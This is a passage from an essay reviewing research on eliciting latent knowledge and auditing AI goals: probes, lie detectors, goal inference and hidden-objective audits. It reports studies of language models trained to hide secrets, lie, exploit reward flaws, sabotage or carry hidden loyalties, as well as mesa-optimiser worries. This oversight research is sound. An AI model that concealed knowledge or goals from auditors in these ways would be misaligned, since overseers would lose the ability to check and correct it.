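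We could instead have the AI bet on whether the diamond will stay this time. Its choice could reflect the fault even if we have no word for it, but only if the bet depends on the diamond itself rather than the picture. The method can also miss knowledge the AI has. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a good model may plan badly, and that a probe might then succeed where their procedure fails.

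### Truth as whatever is consistent

Human labels include human mistakes, which favour the human simulator. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded a language model's activations for both, and subtracted the average for each kind of ending so that a probe couldn't simply read the last word. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

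$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. Only 1 and 0, in either order, give a loss of zero.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. On average across the five models that had not trained on most of those questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of its probes rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from a single model.

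Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe has exactly zero loss if it gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The property could be that a viewer would believe the diamond is there, or that the question has an even number of letters.

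The method's results must therefore depend on what stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many of the probes distinguished the two words perfectly. In another test, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned Alice's opinion, although the method is meant to find what the model knows.

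These prompts were designed to distract, so they don't show how often the method goes wrong in ordinary use. But Farquhar and colleagues also found that taking the direction in which the activations vary most gave similar answers, which suggests that the consistency condition contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts and assumes that the next most prominent is knowledge.

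### Right for Alice, wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which they knew that the model had the right answer. They trained eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, the wrong rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

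They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Such a probe could have learned to track either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output, which agree for Alice and differ for Bob. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the output. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between probes that follow Bob's answers and probes that follow the truth. It recovered 75 per cent when they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 per cent on that harder test, but only 15 per cent when they trained it on all the examples, which is how its inventors intended it to be used.

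In the addition task, the model has to work out the real sum to give Bob's answer, so its output depends on the truth. In another task, the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not". The model could ignore the right answer, yet the probes recovered 86 per cent of the gap, compared with 81 per cent for addition. The probes could evidently detect the right answer even though the model didn't need it, so for Bob's prompts in that task, the result supports only the correlation claim.

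Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector on probe readings for Alice's easy questions and used it to flag readings that differed from the normal pattern. It scored about 0.95 at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector like this could warn us that something is wrong with the vault even if we couldn't find out what.

### Four conditions for a belief

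*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. An internal state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about things that the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it treats a statement and its negation as opposites, and gives the same verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
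- *Uniformity*: one method of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in deciding what to output.

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a model knows. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were right about more than 80 per cent of common facts, and found that accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they included sentences with "not". Coherence alone is also inadequate because, as Farquhar and colleagues pointed out, a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe it" can be just as coherent as one that tracks "it is true".

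Recent work has found that coherence depends on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, and this reversal disappeared only in the middle layers. An early-layer feature that tracks which words usually appear together would produce this pattern, because "Paris" and "capital of France" appear together with or without "not".

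The evidence on uniformity is just as mixed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 by comparing them with classifiers given only the wording. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers transferred well to an unrelated subject, scoring 0.97 on Spanish-English translations, while the wording-only classifiers scored 0.49. But probes trained only on "larger than" scored 0.07 on "smaller than" in a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 in one with 70 billion.

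Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief should be over time. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa, mostly on topics the conversation covers. Pushing the activations in the same direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation. A reporter that was accurate at the start of a long exchange could therefore give reversed answers by the end.

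A language model does at least have a reason to track truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data that grouped true statements with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions. However, the same kind of data also rewards a network for tracking whether a writer is reliable, which is closer to Alice's opinion than to the truth.

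To test whether a model uses an internal state, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest editing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and asking it what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was relying on that state. This is a better test than asking whether the sentence is true, because an edit could change that answer just by making the model more likely to write "false". But they point out that a belief's effect also depends on what the model is doing, since accurate beliefs make an honest model more helpful and a deceptive one more convincing.

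A human simulator's state could meet all four conditions. Suppose the vault's predictor also has to forecast how people will rate the footage. It then needs a state that represents what they will believe, and that state can be accurate on the 1,000 honest recordings, coherent, uniform across subjects and in constant use. The conditions rule it out only if we include cases where people are wrong and check outputs that depend on the diamond itself.

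### Models that conceal what they know

Researchers have also tried to extract knowledge that a model uses but denies having. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A language model acting as an auditor then had to guess the secret. In the most effective methods, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and the model revealed the secret as it continued. These methods didn't require access to the model's internals. Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less.

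*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, which their developers had already trained to conceal facts about politically sensitive topics, so no secret had to be planted. Again, writing the start of the model's reply worked well, as did showing it examples of honest answers or training it further to be honest. Probes detected lies about as well as a language model asked to judge the answers, and used less compute.

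The results are worse when researchers don't know what kind of false belief report to expect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models of up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, as confirmed by their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities got much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

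In all these experiments, people already know the right answer and have words for it. The experiments therefore test whether a method can elicit answers that a model withholds, but not whether a reporter trained on what people can check will stay accurate on what they can't. That problem remains even for methods that work well. *Split Personality Training* (2026), for example, trains an extra persona inside the model to report on its internal states. This persona is a reporter in ARC's sense, and if people can label only the cases they understand, it could learn to report either what the model knows or what a person would believe.

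*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it in deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. ARC had considered similar proposals in 2022. It worried that the model would learn how evaluators at each level of quality produce labels, and would behave badly when asked to satisfy an evaluator at a level for which there had been no labels.

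### Knowing as having information in use

"The predictor knows the diamond is gone" has to mean at least that the predictor has information about the diamond that its outputs depend on, and that a simple reporter can use this information without repeating the predictor's work. The second condition is needed because the planned actions in the input already contain information that meets the first.

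With that addition, most of the argument still holds. Whether an edit makes a diamond appear in the prediction for the afternoon doesn't depend on what anyone thinks the edited state represents. The reporter's answer does have to be about the diamond, but we supply that meaning when we ask the question, and we can sometimes check the answer by opening the vault.

Suppose the predictor's state tracks the weight on the pedestal, which has always correlated with the diamond's presence. Even under content deflation, a reporter that reads this state will be wrong about whether the diamond is there if a thief swaps it for a stone of the same weight, so we would have to test the predictor on such a case.

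ARC wants a model that never gives an answer it knows to be worse than another. If we don't attribute beliefs to the AI, we can say that its answer was false and that the predictor was using information that would have corrected it, but we can't say that the AI believed otherwise, so we can't call it dishonest. The first two claims are enough for guarding a diamond. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to plain questions with clear answers and leave it to human judgement whether the model really knew, so their version doesn't need a theory of belief either.

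The correlation-only view, by contrast, denies that there is any state to find beyond the correlates. On that view, we could judge the reporter only by its record, and a human simulator has the same perfect record on the same 1,000 recordings.

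## Reading an AI's goals from its internals

Two AIs could have the same information about the diamond, and one might use it to guard the vault while the other used it to rob it. To tell them apart, we need to know their goals. But people use "goal" for at least three things:

- a *utility function that fits behaviour*: a score for outcomes such that the system acts roughly as if it were trying to raise the score;
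- an *internal variable that steers actions*: a part of the system that we can edit to make it head for something else;
- the *target of a search*: the standard by which the system compares predicted outcomes.

Agents A, B and C share a policy on the ring, so a utility function that rewards reaching the named cell fits all three equally well. Only B and C have a goal variable that continues to steer them, and only C searches for a route to its target.

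An observer needs a model of the environment to fit a utility function to a system, but the system itself may have none. For example, an observer can describe a doorstop as wanting the door open. If the system reacts to its surroundings, like an animal that goes wherever the food is, its behaviour carries information about them, so the correlation claim is true. If the goal is a steering variable, the editing half of the structured-model claim must hold for the goal. A thermostat's dial meets this requirement because turning it from 19 to 22 degrees has a predictable effect, even though the thermostat has no map of the room. If the goal is the target of a search, the planning claim must be true, unless the system searches by trial and error in the world.

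### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Richens and colleagues draw environment, policy and goal as a triangle, where we can infer something about each from the other two. Their theorem recovers the environment from an agent's policy and goal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead recovers the goal. For example, given the ring and an agent's moves, it might identify cell 4.

An AI's behaviour can be consistent with several different goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The reward depended only on the coin, but the coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Until then, "collect the coin" and "reach the end" had fitted the agent's behaviour equally well.

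Watching the agent in more environments helps. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses game levels in which the true goal and a likely substitute require different behaviour, and scores agents on both. An agent that does badly on both is incompetent, while one that does well only on the substitute is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The scores suggest that the agents usually failed in the second way.

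All this assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goal. If it makes mistakes, we have to infer both the goal and the mistakes from the same moves.

### A good planner or a perverse one

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an AI could learn what people want by watching them. They split a person's policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which can be any function from rewards to policies that satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases.

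Every planner has a negative, $-p$, which does with a reward what $p$ would do with the opposite reward. So

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose an agent on the ring always walks to cell 4. It could be a good planner that gets 1 point for being there, or a perverse planner that loses 1 point for being there and always picks the route with the lowest total score. A helpful assistant would lead the good planner to cell 4 and keep the perverse one away from it. Watching the agent on more rings doesn't help, because both planners would always make the same moves.

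Simplicity doesn't single out the sensible explanation. The perverse one adds only two minus signs, and some absurd explanations are simpler than either. The agent could be indifferent, with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is, or greedy, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does next. Both explanations are about as short as a description of the policy itself. A believable account of a person is longer because it has to specify their biases, for example why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

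Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observing an agent's behaviour and preferring simple explanations will never be enough to work out what it wants. An AI that maximised a reward chosen only because it fits the behaviour could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case. People can judge what others want, so they must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*.

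### What the internals add

An AI's developers can also look inside it and edit it, which makes the absurd explanations quite easy to rule out. Once Agent A has copied its moves, changing its goal has no effect, so it is effectively an indifferent planner. A greedy planner on the ring would store a separate reward for each move from each cell, so one edit would change the move from only one cell. But if we change C's target from cell 4 to cell 1, its moves from all six cells change at once to suit the new target.

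This requires only the part of the structured-model claim about editing, applied to the goal. B would pass the same test. Armstrong and Mindermann count any function from rewards to policies as a planner, so we don't have to show that the system predicts anything.

The minus signs are subtler. Suppose one version of C stores 1 for cell 4 and picks the route with the highest total, and another stores −1 and picks the route with the lowest. Anyone who reads the code can tell them apart, but an engineer would describe the second version as an ordinary planner that minimises costs. Nothing in the code makes −1 a punishment rather than a cost, so content deflation is right about that label. However, both versions go to cell 4, and both would go elsewhere if we moved the stored number.

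A stored value can mislead us if we don't know how the system uses it. If a probe found the −1 and we gave it to another AI as a reward to maximise, that AI would avoid cell 4. To know what a stored value does, we have to raise it and see whether the system seeks the outcome more or less.

To tell a mistake from a preference, we need more, namely the structured-model claim for the part of the world that the agent is wrong about. For example, when a builder bricks up a passage and C walks into the wall, its behaviour is consistent with a preference for walls. But C's table still shows the passage as open, which explains the collision without any such preference.

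Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated grids written as text. They used a probe to reconstruct a rough map from the model's activations, which usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were the best moves on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model often had the right goal but an imprecise map of the grid.

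This evidence is weaker than it looks. On the most maze-like grids, where a single move is usually best, the figure was 37 per cent, and chance might give a quarter to a third. When Arghal and colleagues edited the activations to move the goal or the agent, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before its answer. Editing every layer where it reads the grid is close to giving it a different grid. So the experiment supports the correlation claim, but doesn't show that the model uses the map the probe found to choose its moves.

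### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't use a system's internals, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It follows Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with a goal if doing so helps us predict the system, and MEG measures how much it helps.

For a single choice between $k$ actions, we first imagine an agent that prefers actions with higher utility $U$ but chooses partly at random:

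$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(s,d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(s,d')}}.$$

Here $d$ is the action and $s$ the situation. If $\beta$ is 0, the imagined agent chooses completely at random, and as $\beta$ grows it becomes a perfect optimiser. We pick the $\beta$ that best predicts the real agent and compare the result with random guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\right] - \log \frac{1}{k}.$$

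Suppose cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best $\beta$ is $\log 2$, which makes the imagined mouse go towards the cheese as often as the real one. The average log probability it assigns to the real mouse's moves is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\log \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

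We can also score mice on a different utility function, which is 1 for ending up on the left and −1 for ending up on the right.

| Mouse | Score for getting cheese | Score for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

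The mouse that always avoids cheese scores as highly as the one that always finds it, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a policy a negative score instead. They warn that the result depends heavily on which outcomes we measure. For example, the mouse that always goes left appears to have no goal if we look only at the cheese.

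Easier goals give lower goal-directedness scores, because success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for anything when many policies succeed. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region that counted as the goal, and the best policy's score fell.

The measure is compatible with a deflationary view because it makes no claim about the system's internals. Agents A, B and C get the same score on any utility function. Someone has to choose which outcomes to measure, but after that the score is a fact about how accurate a certain prediction is.

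For the same reason, we can't use the score to predict behavior in new situations. Suppose the cheese is always on the left while we watch. The mouse that seeks cheese and the mouse that always goes left then behave identically, and each scores 0.69 on both utility functions. We can't infer from these scores what either mouse will do when the cheese is on the right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network could eventually show which goal it has, in a way that stays accurate when conditions change.

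### The same goal and a different decision

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. We know that its goal is for patients to recover, that it chooses the best treatment according to its own model, and that this model correctly predicts what each treatment does to its current patients. We now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level.

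Bellot and colleagues describe two models the AI might have. The two models match exactly on present patients, including how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs. They differ on what would happen to the same patients if their blood pressure were different, which nobody has observed.

| Chance of recovery | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
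| Patients on the drug, one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, other model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model gives treatment 1 today. With one model it will keep giving it to patients on the drug, and with the other it will switch. We can't tell which model the AI has from its behaviour so far, however much of it we record. Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can at least rule out some decisions, which is generally easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment.

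Their "world model" only has to represent the AI's decisions mathematically, not describe its architecture, so an instrumentalist could accept both models as descriptions of the AI today. But the AI will act in some way when the first patient on the drug arrives, and we could find out how by testing it on an imaginary patient, if we thought of that test. To predict its choice without the test, we need to know its goal and what it would predict for such patients. Editing its blood-pressure variable might show us the latter.

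### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers have mostly tried to find goals that a developer deliberately trained into a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

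Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents took their place. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in only 13 per cent of attempts, partly because it tended to fix on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic found that these tools and the search of training data were key to success. It had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be too high.

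Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a much wider range of models. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to stop the model from confessing, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour.

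With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. It did best, at 58 per cent, with a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text. Tools that read or edited activations helped on some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the tougher training against confession. One of these activation tools found features about AI regulation, which raised the investigator's success on one model from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the text-based tools raised it to 15 in 16.

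Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This was an easier problem than Sheshadri and colleagues' because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

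None of these audits had to show that a model plans. Most of the planted behaviours are dispositions, such as flattering every user, which a model can have without comparing outcomes. Even "secretly wants the user to become attached", which sounds like a goal, could be a habit of steering conversations in a certain direction.

### Goals and rewards inside language models

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals that nobody had planted. They gave a coding model lists of two to four tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose combined output identified the next task. A readout from these heads described the task correctly about 90 per cent of the time, three tokens before the model began to write the code for it. When they took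 the heads' output from a Python program and copied it into the model while it was completing a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same task in C++.

This is a steering variable, but the model doesn't carry it forward from token to token. A transformer can't pass a running state forward for more tokens than it has layers left. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code written so far and picks what remains. To test this, they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read in the task description, and the model switched to the other task about 94 per cent of the time. They also replaced the progress signal with one from a run in which more tasks were done. The model skipped ahead as predicted in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when they used random heads.

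Agent B compares its goal with its progress by subtracting its counter from its goal, then acts on the difference. This doesn't require the model to predict outcomes. The goal in these experiments was also stated in the prompt, whereas an auditor worries about goals that come from training. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried their readout on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Before the model answered a user who was fed up with her husband, the readout mentioned drastic action. They present this only as an example.

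Tools that put activations into words can also produce false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims made by one such tool, and found that longer training could make it worse at some auditing tasks.

Several studies have looked for something like a reward. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of neurons that encode how well the model's reasoning is likely to turn out, and others that encode surprises in that estimate. The first set is useful as a measure of confidence, but it doesn't reveal the model's goals, because a model could estimate its chance of success at a task whatever its goals were.

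*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to reading a model's goals. It has two models choose between pairs of tasks, fits a utility to each task and trains a linear probe to predict these utilities from activations. Pushing activations along the probe's direction changes what the models choose. The probe's readings flip sign when a model takes on an evil persona. The direction therefore seems to track how much the current persona favours a task, so an auditor could get opposite readings under different personas.

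A utility function that fits one set of choices well may not govern other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each subject predicted 94 per cent of new choices by seven models, yet the preferences failed to work as incentives in further experiments. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results, and the preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. These goals are utility functions fitted to behaviour, and how well they fit depends on which behaviour we look at.

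### Is there a single goal to read?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives the best-known reason to look for a hidden goal. They argued that training might produce a network that searches for plans, and such a network needs a standard for comparing them. Training tests only the results, so any standard that leads to good results in training can survive. In new situations the network may still search just as well but pursue the wrong goal.

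*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) defines a *mesa-optimizer* as a network that searches internally according to an explicit objective, called the *mesa-objective*. Because the goal here is the target of a search, the argument depends on the planning claim.

Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and noted that a learned algorithm that isn't an optimiser might not push its objective to harmful extremes. Taufeeque and colleagues present their Sokoban network as a real, small-scale mesa-optimiser because it has a planning process and a learned value function. But they consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

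Part of the worry doesn't depend on search. The agent that ignored the coin still moved through the level competently, and a habit of running to the right would be enough to explain what it did. Planning makes a wrong goal more dangerous because a planner can pursue it in situations that no habit covers. If an unfamiliar obstacle blocked the level, an agent acting on habit might keep running into it, while a planner would look for a way round.

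The main reply is that training may produce many habits, each triggered by different circumstances, instead of a search with one target. Shard theory is the best-known version. A delivery robot, for example, might head for the charger when its battery is low, follow people who are carrying parcels, and otherwise go to the loading bay. In the warehouse where it trained, these habits get parcels delivered. We could fit a utility function to the robot's behavior, but the function would be little more than a list of the habits. If a person carries a parcel out of the building while the battery is low, the robot's action depends on which habit is stronger, and we can't infer that from the description "it wants to deliver parcels".

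Some evidence supports this picture. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids. GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always suppress this association. The Craftax agent described earlier, whose goals researchers could partly redirect, also seemed to rely on goal-specific reflexes.

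The reply weakens the case for a hidden master goal, but it doesn't show that such a system is safe. A strong habit of grabbing resources could do harm even if it served no further goal. The reply also doesn't rule out planning, since one of the system's habits could be to search for a plan when a problem looks hard. An auditor would then find a real search whose target changes with the circumstances.

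### Why auditing needs less than prediction

The correlation claim is enough for an auditor who wants to discover a bad goal. In Anthropic's example, the interpretability tools only had to provide a hint about bottled water, because the agent could check the hint by talking to the model. A hint can come from a probe, the training data or a strange completion. If it comes from a probe, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the internal state that the probe detected.

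Showing that a model has no bad goals is much harder. A probe that finds nothing may have missed a goal that is stored in another form, or one that the model computes only when the right opportunity arises, as the vault's predictor did with the view behind the screen. An empty search is reassuring only if auditors know where the model's goals are and that its actions depend on them. This is the structured-model claim applied to goals, and researchers have so far established it only for simple cases, such as the next item on a list of coding tasks.

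To predict behaviour outside training, we need to know what the system steers towards, what it would predict in the new situation, and how it gets from these to an action. Knowing the medical AI's goal was no use without knowing its model of blood pressure. If the planning claim is true and the search controls the action, a short description of the goal can replace a very long list of behaviours, because we can work out what a competent planner would do. If the system runs on habits, reading "the goal" would not let us predict its behaviour. We could still predict it, but we would need to know what triggers each habit and how strong it is.
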